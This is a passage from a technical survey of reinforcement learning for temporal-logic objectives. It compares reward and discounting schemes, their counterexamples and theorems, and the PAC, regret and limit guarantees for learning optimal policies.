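The average-reward machine that Le and colleagues constructed ranks policies correctly, but it can have far too many states to learn with. Most practical methods instead reward visits to the accepting states or transitions of the product and use a standard algorithm to add up the rewards. A run satisfies a Büchi condition exactly when it makes infinitely many accepting visits, but a discounted sum also depends on how soon the visits begin and how quickly they follow each other, neither of which affects whether the run satisfies the formula.

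### Rewards from a Rabin condition

An early attempt came from Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They used deterministic Rabin automata and gave each pair, with its green set $G_i$ and red set $B_i$, its own reward function on the product:

$$W_i(s) = \begin{cases} w_G & \text{if } s \in G_i \\ w_B & \text{if } s \in B_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad w_G > 0 > w_B.$$

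The learner solves one discounted problem for each pair, producing one policy each time. A graph search then shows which of these policies, if any, satisfy the formula with probability 1. According to the paper's theorem, this procedure finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 if one exists, provided that γ is close enough to 1 and $w_B$ is negative enough. The intuition is that a γ near 1 gives endless green visits a very high value, while a heavy penalty makes endless red visits reduce the return too much.

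Hahn and colleagues showed in 2018 that the theorem is false. Their first counterexample is a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner, the two neighbouring cells are labelled $g_0$ and $g_1$, and the opposite corner is labelled b, for "bad". In each cell the agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and otherwise to the other cell in its column. The formula (FG $g_0$ ∨ FG $g_1$) ∧ G ¬b requires the agent to settle in one of the neighbouring cells and never enter the bad one.

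The agent can do this easily by going once and then resting. But under each Rabin pair, it earns reward in only one of the two resting places. An agent learning from the $g_0$ pair that lands on $g_1$ earns nothing by resting there, so it sets off again and may end up in the bad cell. Its highest possible probability of reaching the rewarded cell is $1/(2-p)$ under one pair and $1/(1+p)$ under the other, and both equal $2/3$ when $p = 1/2$. The graph search would correctly reject both policies, so the method would find nothing, although a perfect policy exists.

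Choosing different numbers would not have made the approach work. A later impossibility proof, in a volume edited by Bouajjani, Holík and Wu, implies that Rabin automata cannot be used directly for model-free learning without extra memory. This is because a direct translation works only if memoryless policies suffice for both the property and its complement. The complement of a Rabin condition is a Streett condition, which can require memory, as in the example of the robot at the crossroads.

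### A fixed reward for each accepting visit

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata avoid this problem because they have no red sets or competing pairs. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019) give a fixed positive reward for accepting visits and discount in the ordinary way. Their automata can have several accepting sets, and the run must visit each of them infinitely often. The method therefore keeps a list, the "accepting frontier", of the sets the agent still has to visit. It rewards a visit to a set on the list, removes that set, and resets the list once the agent has visited every set.

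They state two theorems for finite MDPs. Under the first, the method finds a "satisfying" policy if one exists, where "satisfying" means only that the satisfaction probability is above 0. Under the second, which is much stronger, the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. To prove the second, they assume that γ is "properly tuned" and then assert that the expected reward from a state equals the satisfaction probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the state but not on the policy.

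That last step fails for a constant γ, because two policies can collect rewards at different rates. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a simple example. Action A leads for certain to a loop that passes an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, the two actions are worth

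$$\text{A: } \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{B: } \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent prefers B if $\alpha > 1/(1+\gamma)$. The paper claims that this holds for every γ once α exceeds one half, which is slightly too strong. With γ = 0.99, the agent prefers any gamble with more than about a 50.3% chance of success to certain success. Raising γ makes this worse because the cut-off falls towards one half.

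The second counterexample by Hahn and colleagues shows the same thing for the formula G ¬b ∧ GF g. They aimed it at the Rabin rewards, but its red set is empty, so those rewards reduce to a fixed reward per accepting transition. The counterexample therefore also applies to a constant reward with a constant discount. One action guarantees success, but when the gamble's probability $p$ is above one half, the policy with the highest average reward gambles, as does the policy with the highest discounted reward when γ is large.

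The frontier list causes a separate problem. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested it on a robot in a building with eight rooms around a corridor. The robot must enter two of the rooms infinitely often and never enter four others. As long as the robot avoids the forbidden rooms, the automaton stays in a single state, so a memoryless policy fails in the corridor for the same reason as at the crossroads. In this example the frontier depends on the history as well as the automaton's current state, whereas Hasanbeig and colleagues had argued that it depends only on the current state.

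Oura and colleagues fixed this by adding one bit of memory per accepting set, and Q-learning then found a policy that serves both rooms. They also proved that if any policy satisfies the formula with positive probability, then so does every policy that maximises the discounted reward, provided γ is above some threshold. This guarantee is weak, since a policy that succeeds one time in a million meets it. They left maximising the satisfaction probability to future work.

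### The discount threshold at the junction

The robot at the junction has a different problem. Both of its routes lead to the same patrol loop, so the rate of visits is the same once it arrives. What differs is the delay. If $L$ is the value on arrival at the loop, then

$$\text{shortcut} = 0.9\,\gamma L, \qquad\qquad \text{corridor} = \gamma^{21} L.$$

The size of the reward cancels out. The corridor has the higher discounted return only if $\gamma^{20} > 0.9$, so γ must exceed about 0.9947, and at γ = 0.99 the robot therefore takes the shortcut.

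For a corridor of $n$ cells and a shortcut that fails with probability $r$, the condition is $\gamma > (1-r)^{1/n}$. When $r$ is small, this means that $1-\gamma$ must be below roughly $r/n$. The smallest adequate γ therefore rises both with the length of the safe route and with the reliability of the risky one:

| Length of corridor | Shortcut fails 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 1,000 |
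|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cells | 0.9947 | 0.9995 | 0.99995 |
| 200 cells | 0.99947 | 0.99995 | 0.999995 |
| 2,000 cells | 0.999947 | 0.999995 | 0.9999995 |

To choose γ safely, a designer would need an upper limit on how long the safe route can take and a lower limit on how risky a shortcut can be, and neither is available in an unknown environment. Any γ the designer picks will be too low if the corridor is long enough. For example, γ = 0.99999 is too low once the corridor has more than about 10,500 cells, even if the shortcut fails one time in ten. Raising γ during training does not solve the problem either, because the learner cannot determine when γ has passed the threshold.

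Ordinary discounting therefore fails both by penalising slow routes and by favouring loops that visit accepting states more often. A larger γ corrects only the first bias.

### Ending the run at random

In the 2018 paper that refuted the Rabin reward scheme, Hahn and colleagues proposed one that removes both biases. They add a target state $t$ to the product. Whenever the agent takes an accepting transition, the run ends in $t$ with probability $1-\zeta$ and otherwise continues. The agent's only objective is to reach $t$. A program can make this random choice itself, so the scheme requires no knowledge of the environment's probabilities.

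A run with $n$ accepting transitions reaches $t$ with probability $1-\zeta^n$, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1. Neither the delay nor the gap between visits appears in this expression. The expression does give some credit to runs that make a few accepting visits and then fail. For a policy with satisfaction probability $a$, the probability $p(\zeta)$ of reaching $t$ obeys

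$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\, f,$$

where $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the set of states where it will stay for ever. As ζ approaches 1, the undeserved credit disappears.

The theorem follows from this inequality. Let δ be the difference in satisfaction probability between the best memoryless policy and the best suboptimal one, and let $f_{\max}$ be the largest $f$ of any memoryless policy. If $(1-\zeta) f_{\max} < \delta$, every suboptimal policy has a lower probability of reaching $t$ than an optimal one, so every policy that maximises the probability of reaching $t$ also maximises the satisfaction probability.

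If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, there is no threshold, because $p(\zeta) = 1$ only when $a = 1$. At the junction, taking the corridor leads to $t$ with probability 1 and taking the shortcut leads there with probability 0.9, even if $\zeta$ is only 0.5 and the corridor is very long.

But if the best achievable probability is below 1, the threshold matters. Suppose the corridor is closed and a door opens onto a second patrol loop, which has a station of its own. The robot gets there without risk, but each lap carries the corner-cutting robot's one-in-a-million risk of falling down a stairwell, so the satisfaction probability is 0, against 0.9 for the shortcut. With a fall probability of ρ per lap, the robot on the new loop reaches $t$ with probability

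$$\frac{1-\zeta}{1-\zeta+\zeta\rho}.$$

For ζ = 0.99 this is about 0.9999, so the learner picks the loop on which the robot is certain to fall eventually. It picks the shortcut only if ζ exceeds about 0.999991, a threshold the designer can't work out without knowing about the stairwell.

Even where theory allows any ζ, a low value can make learning unreliable in practice. Hahn and colleagues built a model called "deferred" with two chains of states. One chain consists of accepting transitions but ends in a region with none. The other has no accepting transitions until it reaches a region where they recur forever. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, its value at ζ = 0.5 is within a millionth of 1, the value of the correct chain. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each. At low ζ, the learned values of the two chains were equal, so the learner chose between them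 at random and satisfied the formula half the time. As ζ rose, the satisfaction probability jumped from 0.5 to 1.

A high ζ delays the reward. At ζ = 0.9999, a successful run makes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it ends. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) therefore give a reward of 1 at every accepting transition and still end the run with probability $1-\zeta$ each time. The expected total reward is $p(\zeta)/(1-\zeta)$, so the ranking of policies is unchanged, but the agent learns from its first accepting transition.

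They also noticed that the coin is unnecessary. A run is still going after $i$ accepting transitions with probability $\zeta^i$, so a reward of $\zeta^i$ for the next one gives the same expected total without ending any runs. They describe the rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward".

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, kept some discounting everywhere but made it much weaker outside accepting states. In an accepting state, the reward is $1-\gamma_B$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_B$. In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is closer to 1. The return of a run $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ is

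$$G = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} R(s_i) \prod_{j=0}^{i-1} \Gamma(s_j),$$

where $R$ and Γ are the reward and discount factor of each state. If γ were exactly 1, a run with $n$ accepting visits would have a return of $1-\gamma_B^n$. That is the ζ scheme again, with $\gamma_B$ in the role of ζ.

Their theorem says that the value of every policy converges to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that $\gamma_B$ also approaches 1 but more slowly, so that

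$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B} \to 0.$$

Voloshin and colleagues' gamble shows why the ratio matters. With both factors at 0.99, the certain loop is worth about 0.50 and the gamble is worth α. If both factors approach 1 at the same rate, the certain loop's value stays near 0.50. Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments used $\gamma_B$ = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, which makes the ratio 0.001. The certain loop is then worth 0.999, so the agent would wrongly prefer the gamble only if α were above 0.999.

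Since there are finitely many memoryless policies, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability once γ is above some threshold. The proof sets this threshold using the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of any two policies, which nobody knows in advance. Delay still reduces the return because γ applies in every corridor cell, so the condition at the junction is again $\gamma^{20} > 0.9$. The two factors remove the bias towards frequent visits in the limit, but they don't change the table of corridor lengths.

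Every discount factor in this scheme is below 1, so Q-learning converges to a unique solution. Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme on a grid where the robot sometimes slips sideways. The shortest route from one corner to a safe resting place had a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, the robot had learned a detour with no such risk. But the product had only 80 states, and the product for their other task, in which a robot shuttles between a baby and a charging dock, had 940.

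Hahn, Perez and colleagues compared these options in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020). They note that the two-discount scheme gives rewards more often than the reduction to reachability, but that it is hard to combine with off-the-shelf learning software and its two parameters depend on each other. They prefer a scheme with a single discount parameter.

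### Discounting only at accepting states

Voloshin and colleagues call their version "eventual discounting". The reward is 1 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, and time counts only in accepting states:

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \Gamma_i \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s_i \text{ accepting}\}\right], \qquad \Gamma_i = \gamma^{\,\text{number of accepting visits before step } i}.$$

This rule uses states instead of transitions but is otherwise the one Hahn and colleagues published in 2020. The newer paper adds a bound that holds at any given γ.

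No discount applies on the way to the loop, so a run that reaches it is worth $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = 1/(1-\gamma)$ at the junction. With γ = 0.99, the corridor is worth 100 and the shortcut 90. With γ = 0.5, they are worth 2 and 1.8. The corridor is worth more for every γ between 0 and 1, whatever its length, so the threshold of 0.9947 no longer applies. The scheme also ranks the gamble's options correctly, since A is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and B only α times as much.

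What remains is the undeserved credit for runs that make some accepting visits and then fail. Let $O_\pi$ be the average number of accepting visits among the failing runs of policy π. Voloshin and colleagues prove that

$$\left|(1-\gamma)V_\pi - \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{formula})\right| \le \log(1/\gamma)\, O_\pi.$$

It follows that the satisfaction probability of the policy with the highest value is below the best possible one by at most

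$$2\log(1/\gamma)\, \sup_\pi O_\pi.$$

At the junction, a failing run never passes the station, so $O_\pi = 0$ and the bound is 0. On the loop with the stairwell, a failing run passes the station a million times on average. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 20,000, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01, $1-\gamma$ would have to be about five in a billion.

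With finitely many states and actions, $\sup_\pi O_\pi$ is finite, because only the deterministic memoryless policies need to be considered and there are finitely many of them. With infinitely many policies, it may be infinite. For example, if the robot can choose how sharply to cut the corner, so that its risk of falling on each lap can be any number above 0, then for every limit on the number of visits before a fall, some policy exceeds it. Voloshin and colleagues describe such policies as indistinguishable from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe". They argue that computers have finite precision, so only finitely many policies are possible in practice. That is true, but the supremum can still be so large that the bound is useless for any γ that a learner could work with.

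### The cost of not discounting

Giving non-accepting states a discount factor of 1 removes the discount threshold, but it also removes a useful effect of ordinary discounting. Suppose two tables of values differ by at most $d$. If every state has the discount factor γ, one round of exact updates brings them to within $\gamma d$ of each other, and further rounds shrink the difference toward zero. This property, called contraction, means that the learner's initial guesses eventually stop mattering. Under eventual discounting, updates shrink the difference only in accepting states. Elsewhere the factor is 1, so if the initial estimate for the stuck state is too high, it is never corrected, as in a model checker that starts from too high a value. If that estimate is 100, with γ = 0.99, the learner will always value the shortcut as highly as the corridor.

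Waiting and advancing in a corridor cell are also tied again, because delay does not lower the value. Mungojerrie, the software that Hahn and colleagues wrote for their experiments, breaks such ties by picking at random among the actions with the highest value. This gets the robot through the corridor with probability 1, as long as the program detects the ties.

Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme breaks the tie between waiting and advancing by making waiting strictly worse. But at γ = 0.99999, a wasted step lowers the value by only one part in 100,000. Moving γ closer to 1 to preserve the value of slow routes also makes it harder to distinguish progress from waiting.

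Average reward also avoids penalizing delay. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* reports that it works better than discounted methods for a class of liveness formulas when the agent learns without resets.

| Scheme | Parameter and its limit | What the theorem says | Can a designer choose it without knowing the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin rewards (Sadigh and colleagues) | γ → 1, with a large penalty for red states | Finds a policy with satisfaction probability 1 if one exists; counterexamples refute this | No; in some environments no setting works |
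| Fixed reward, constant discount (Hasanbeig and colleagues) | γ "properly tuned" | Highest reward implies highest satisfaction probability; counterexamples refute this for constant γ | No; a γ near 1 can favour a gamble over a certainty |
| Random ending (Hahn and colleagues) | ζ → 1 | Above a threshold, every optimal policy for reaching the target is optimal for the formula | Yes, if some policy succeeds with probability 1; otherwise no |
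| Two discount factors (Bozkurt and colleagues) | γ → 1 and $\gamma_B$ → 1, with $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ → 0 | Values converge to satisfaction probabilities; above a threshold for γ, the best policy for the reward is optimal for the formula | No; the threshold depends on delays and on differences between policies |
| Eventual discounting (Voloshin and colleagues) | γ → 1 | The shortfall in satisfaction probability is at most $2\log(1/\gamma)\sup_\pi O_\pi$ | Yes, if some policy succeeds with probability 1; otherwise no |

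## What exact tables guarantee, and after how many samples

A learner with an exact table will find the policy most likely to satisfy the formula if training never stops and the reward scheme and discount factors give that policy the highest return in the environment. How long this takes depends on transition probabilities that the learner does not know, and for liveness properties no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

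### Why Q-learning converges on the product

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning converges on finite MDPs with discounted reward. The product of a finite environment and an automaton is such an MDP, because its transition probabilities stay fixed during training and the reward depends only on the current transition. The theorem therefore applies, and every table entry converges to the optimal action value with probability 1, under conditions on exploration, step size and discounting.

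The learner must update every action in every state infinitely often. The robot at the junction cannot leave the patrol loop or the stuck state once it enters, so somebody has to return it to the start from time to time. Returning it too often also breaks the condition. If every episode lasts ten steps, the robot never gets past the tenth of the 20 corridor cells, and its estimates for the other ten never change.

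The step sizes α for each cell must add up to infinity, and their squares must add up to a finite number. Setting α = 1/n for the n-th update of a cell satisfies both requirements. The first lets an estimate move as far as it needs to from its initial guess, and the second makes the noise average out. If α is constant, the noise never averages out. With γ = 0.999, which is high enough for the junction, and arrival on the loop worth 1, the corridor is worth 0.979 and the shortcut 0.899. If α stays at 0.1, sixteen successful shortcuts in a row lift the shortcut's estimate from its true value to above the corridor's, and in a long training run this will happen repeatedly. For this reason, Yang and colleagues modified the Mungojerrie software before running their experiments, so that α shrank as 10/(10 + t) at learning step t.

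Finally, the discount factor must be below 1 in every state, so the theorem does not cover schemes that discount only at accepting visits.

Once every error is smaller than half the gap between the best actions and the rest, picking the action with the highest estimate gives an optimal policy. With a finite table, the errors must eventually become this small, but there is no way to tell when they have, because neither the errors nor the gap is known during learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls existing algorithms with optimality guarantees impractical because it is unclear how to choose the parameters their guarantees depend on and they need so many samples.

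### No sample size works everywhere

A PAC guarantee would bound the number of samples needed. Yang and colleagues call a formula learnable if a single algorithm works in every finite MDP, returning a policy within ε of the best satisfaction probability, with probability at least 1 − δ, after N samples. N may grow at most polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. They prove that an LTL formula is learnable if and only if it is finitary, which rules out every nontrivial liveness property.

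The negative half of the theorem covers even learners that can sample any action in any state at will, without having to get there first. Its proof uses two MDPs that are almost identical. In both, the agent starts in state g and should eventually reach state h (F h), and there is a dead end q. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to h with probability p, action 2 leads to q with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in g. The second MDP swaps the two actions. In either one, an agent that always takes the right action reaches h with probability 1. The argument then runs as follows:

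1. Until some sample leaves g, both MDPs produce exactly the same data.
2. Whichever action takes the agent out of g leads to h in one MDP and to q in the other. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two MDPs therefore add up to 1, so for ε below one half no policy is near-optimal in both.
3. A learner that has seen nothing leave g therefore has at most a 50% chance of outputting a near-optimal policy in at least one of the two MDPs.
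4. The probability that N samples include a transition out of g is at most $1-(1-p)^N$.

Together these steps give the lower bound

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.1, the bound works out as follows:

| p | Highest chance of seeing the transition in a million samples | Samples needed for 90% confidence, at least |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | almost 100% | 1,600 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 63% | 1.6 million |
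| $10^{-9}$ | 0.1% | 1.6 billion |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.0001% | 1.6 trillion |

Both MDPs have three states and two actions whatever p is, so no formula in the permitted quantities can keep up as p shrinks.

The same construction works for GF station. Here g becomes a patrol loop that passes a station, h becomes another such loop, and q becomes a room without a station. On each lap of the first loop, one action moves the robot to the second loop with probability p, and the other moves it to the room with probability p. Staying on the first loop forever would also satisfy the formula but has probability 0, so the robot again has to learn which action is which. Yang and colleagues prove that every non-finitary formula allows such a construction. Each formula has either an accepting run that repeats a cycle, where switching to a fixed continuation after any number of repetitions makes the run rejecting,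 or a rejecting run that such a switch makes accepting. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved the weaker result that no PAC algorithm works for the whole class of safety properties or the whole class of reachability properties.

The theorem applies to the whole procedure that turns samples into a policy, so no choice of reward scheme can avoid it. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the discounted objectives used in practice are PAC-learnable at any fixed parameter setting, but such a guarantee would cover the discounted reward rather than satisfaction of the formula.

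The proof for finitary formulas uses an automaton that runs alongside the environment, a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and a known PAC algorithm for tasks of fixed length H. A task such as "reach the station within 200 steps" is therefore learnable, although the sample bound contains terms that grow with the third and fourth powers of H.

The hard cases matter in practice when the rare event is a failure. If the corner-cutting robot has a one-in-a-million risk of falling on each lap, it will usually complete a great many laps before it falls, and a learner that has not yet seen a fall has no evidence against cutting the corner. The hard cases are arguably unrealistic for F h. With p = $10^{-9}$, even the best policy needs a billion steps on average to reach h, and few people would wait that long.

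### Fifteen algorithms on the two MDPs

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms show this dependence on p. They combined five reward schemes from Sadigh, Bozkurt, Hahn and their colleagues with three tabular learning methods, Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA. They first tested F h in the two-MDP environment, with p between 0.001 and 0.1 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. They then used a grid world with traps, in which the agent often fails to move. For each setting, they repeated training until they could precisely estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum.

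For every p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. With smaller p, the rise came only after more samples. The other algorithms and the grid world gave similar results. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies, so a given number of samples might give a success rate near 0 or near 1. Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate as growing exponentially, but they spaced their values of p geometrically. On that scale, growth in proportion to 1/p, like that of their lower bound, would also look exponential.

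### Knowing how rare a transition can be

Several groups have restored a PAC guarantee by giving the learner one more piece of information. The most direct choice is a lower limit $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition. If an action could lead to some state, then n tries all miss that state with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. After

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

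tries without seeing the transition, the learner can conclude that it does not exist, with at most a probability δ of error. For δ = 0.01 this takes 44 tries if $p_{\min}$ is 0.1 and 4.6 million if it is one in a million.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger used this idea in a 2019 algorithm for reaching a goal. According to Yang and colleagues, the algorithm runs for a given time and then returns a policy with a bound on how far it is from optimal. The bound can be 1, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities never differ by more than 1.

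The guarantee depends on the supplied limit being correct. Suppose we assume $p_{\min}$ = 0.001 for the corner-cutting robot. After 4,603 laps without a fall, the learner concludes with 99% confidence that the loop has no exit. But the true risk is one in a million per lap, so the robot has a more than 99.5% chance of completing that many laps without a fall, and the learner will almost certainly accept a policy whose satisfaction probability is 0.

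### Knowing how long to watch

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a length of time instead of a probability. Under a fixed memoryless policy, a run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state of such a set twice. The MDP's ε-recurrence time, T, is the maximum over all deterministic memoryless policies. A run of T steps is therefore nearly always long enough to show which states the robot will keep revisiting.

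Their algorithm starts by treating every untried action as a guaranteed success. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, records what happens and starts again. After k tries of an action in a state, it replaces the optimistic assumption with the observed frequencies. It stops when the current policy can no longer reach any poorly sampled action within T steps. The policy it returns is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of steps spent on policies worse than 9ε from the optimum is at most about

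$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

A polynomial sample bound can still be very large. Perez and colleagues tested a grid world with a trap, in which the agent had to visit two cells infinitely often. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, T was 19, and they chose ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. To guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the optimum, their formula gives a k of about 71 million samples per state-action pair, or 3.4 billion in total. The program took about 40 minutes. Every policy they saw it return was exactly optimal, and they suggest that k may be larger than necessary in practice.

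Supplying T is also difficult because it is a maximum over all policies, including bad ones, so a rare accident under any one policy can make it very large. At the junction T is about 40 steps, but if the robot can also cut the corner with a one-in-a-million risk per lap, T for ε = 0.05 rises to about 30 million. Perez and colleagues show how to bound T using $p_{\min}$, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. In their grid world, where the smallest transition probability is 0.2, the bound is more than 20 billion steps, while T itself is 19.

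### Limiting the expected delay

*Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) lets the user decide how much delay is acceptable. A policy's expected conditional distance is the average number of steps it takes to reach the goal, counting runs that never reach it as 0. If the goal is the patrol loop, this distance is 21 for the corridor and 0.9 for the shortcut. The user sets a limit ℓ, and the algorithm looks for a policy that is nearly the best among those with a distance of at most ℓ. The number of near-optimality failures is polynomial in ℓ and the usual quantities.

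If ℓ is at least the distance of some optimal policy, this is an ordinary PAC guarantee. If ℓ is too small, the guarantee still holds, but the learner is looking only for the best policy that ℓ permits. With ℓ = 10 at the junction, that policy picks the corridor at random about 45% of the time and succeeds with probability 0.945. By contrast, assuming too high a $p_{\min}$ can make the guarantee false.

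*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026), by Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, makes it clear why this works. If the expected distance is at most L, a run rarely reaches the goal for the first time after much more than L steps. Cutting every run off after

$$H = \frac{2(L+1)}{\varepsilon}$$

steps changes the probability of success by at most ε/2. For L = 21 and ε = 0.01, H is 4,400. The cut-off turns "eventually" into a deadline, and formulas with deadlines are the ones that Yang and colleagues proved learnable.

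Some dependence on the distance is unavoidable. Svoboda and colleagues construct an environment where the learner needs about ℓ steps on average to reach the only state with a choice, and has to guess until then. The dependence remains even if the learner knows which transitions are possible. The distance can be very large even in small environments. If a robot has to succeed at three steps in a row, each with probability 0.1, and any failure sends it back to the start, the expected distance is at least 1,000.

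A limit on delay is enough for F goal but not for GF station. Reducing GF station to reaching a goal also requires the learner to know which transitions are possible, and Svoboda and colleagues assume this knowledge for that step. The corner-cutting robot reaches its loop quickly, so its distance is short, but it still has to discover that the loop has an exit.

### Small regret

A learner can also aim to do well on average during training. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, define regret after K episodes as

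$$R(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(v^* - v_k\right),$$

where $v^*$ is the best satisfaction probability and $v_k$ that of the policy in episode k. Given $p_{\min}$, their algorithm first finds out which transitions are possible and uses them to identify the accepting end components. It then learns to reach these while avoiding the other end components, giving untested actions the benefit of the doubt. Each episode has a deadline, after which the agent starts again. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret grows roughly like √K, so the average shortfall per episode tends to 0.

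In experiments on a grid world, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than the one by Perez and colleagues. Its general regret bound is informative only when it is below K, the number of episodes, because regret can never exceed K. The bound depends on the longest deadline, and the only general limit on that deadline grows exponentially with the number of states. For the junction's 32 states, Majumdar and colleagues' formulas give an informative bound only after more than $10^{40}$ episodes. The deadlines the algorithm sets in practice may be far shorter than that limit.

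A learner with small regret can also keep producing bad policies forever. For example, a learner that outputs a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one in all others, has a regret of at most √K after K episodes. Palasamudram and colleagues therefore consider regret guarantees significantly weaker than convergence guarantees.

### Exactly optimal after an unknown stage

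When $p_{\min}$ or a similar parameter is unknown, a learner can guess it and make the guess steadily more cautious. Le and colleagues did this with the discount factor in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*. In round k, their algorithm calls a PAC learner for discounted reward with γ = 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². At that γ, a difference of d in average reward becomes a difference of about dk in discounted reward, which eventually exceeds the tolerance. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

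With probability 1, there is therefore a round after which every policy has exactly the optimal average reward. Together with the translation of formulas into average-reward machines, this shows that a learner can find optimal policies in the limit for every LTL formula without knowing the probabilities in advance, which settled an open problem that Alur and colleagues had posed. But the learner has to run on the very large reward machine that the translation produces.

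Palasamudram and colleagues apply the same strategy directly to reaching a goal. In stage k, they use $2^{-k}$ as the tolerance $\varepsilon_k$, the failure probability $\delta_k$, and the guess $p_k$ for the smallest transition probability. The algorithm simulates the environment many times and estimates each transition probability as its observed frequency minus a margin of error. It computes two bounds on the value of every state, one assuming that the leftover probability always leads to success and one assuming that it always leads to failure. The stage ends with a policy based on the upper bounds.

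The proof has three steps:

1. Once $p_k$ is no larger than the true $p_{\min}$, the assumption behind the PAC guarantee holds. With enough simulations, the stage's policy is within $\varepsilon_k$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta_k$.
2. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so there is a positive gap $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ between the best value and the next best. Once $\varepsilon_k$ is smaller than this gap, a policy within $\varepsilon_k$ of the optimum must be optimal.
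3. The failure probabilities $2^{-k}$ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

At the junction, the smallest transition probability and the gap between corridor and shortcut are both 0.1, though neither value is given to the learner. Steps 1 and 2 apply from stage 4 onwards, because $2^{-4} = 0.0625$ is below 0.1, and the expected number of stages with a wrong policy from then on is at most 1/8. If the shortcut failed only one time in a million, the two steps would apply from stage 20.

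Palasamudram and colleagues say that Le and colleagues proved only convergence in value, but the theorem by Le and colleagues also guarantees exactly optimal policies from some round on. The newer result has the advantage of tying the decisive stage to features of the environment, and it comes with an implementation. Palasamudram and colleagues also derive a general lower bound on the gap. For an environment like the junction, this bound is around $10^{-186}$, which would put the decisive stage beyond 600 instead of at 4. With 32 states, two actions and random exploration half the time, the proof would also require more than $10^{57}$ simulations for stage 4 alone.

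Their program uses practical adjustments and does much better. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policy's success probability settled at a median stage of 2. In the "dining philosophers" benchmark, a classic problem about processes that share resources, the learner had a good policy by stage 2, when its success probability settled, but the upper and lower bounds needed to confirm this began to converge only around stage 16.

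### What a network lacks

The second step of this proof depends on having finitely many policies. Many neural networks output action probabilities that can vary continuously. If such a network takes the shortcut with probability x, the robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 − 0.1x. Training can push x towards 0, but x never reaches 0 with the usual output functions. Some policies are therefore arbitrarily close to optimal without being optimal, so no tolerance, however tight, guarantees that a nearly optimal policy is optimal. A network that always picks the action with the highest estimate avoids this problem in a finite environment. But when positions or joint angles vary continuously, there are infinitely many deterministic policies too.

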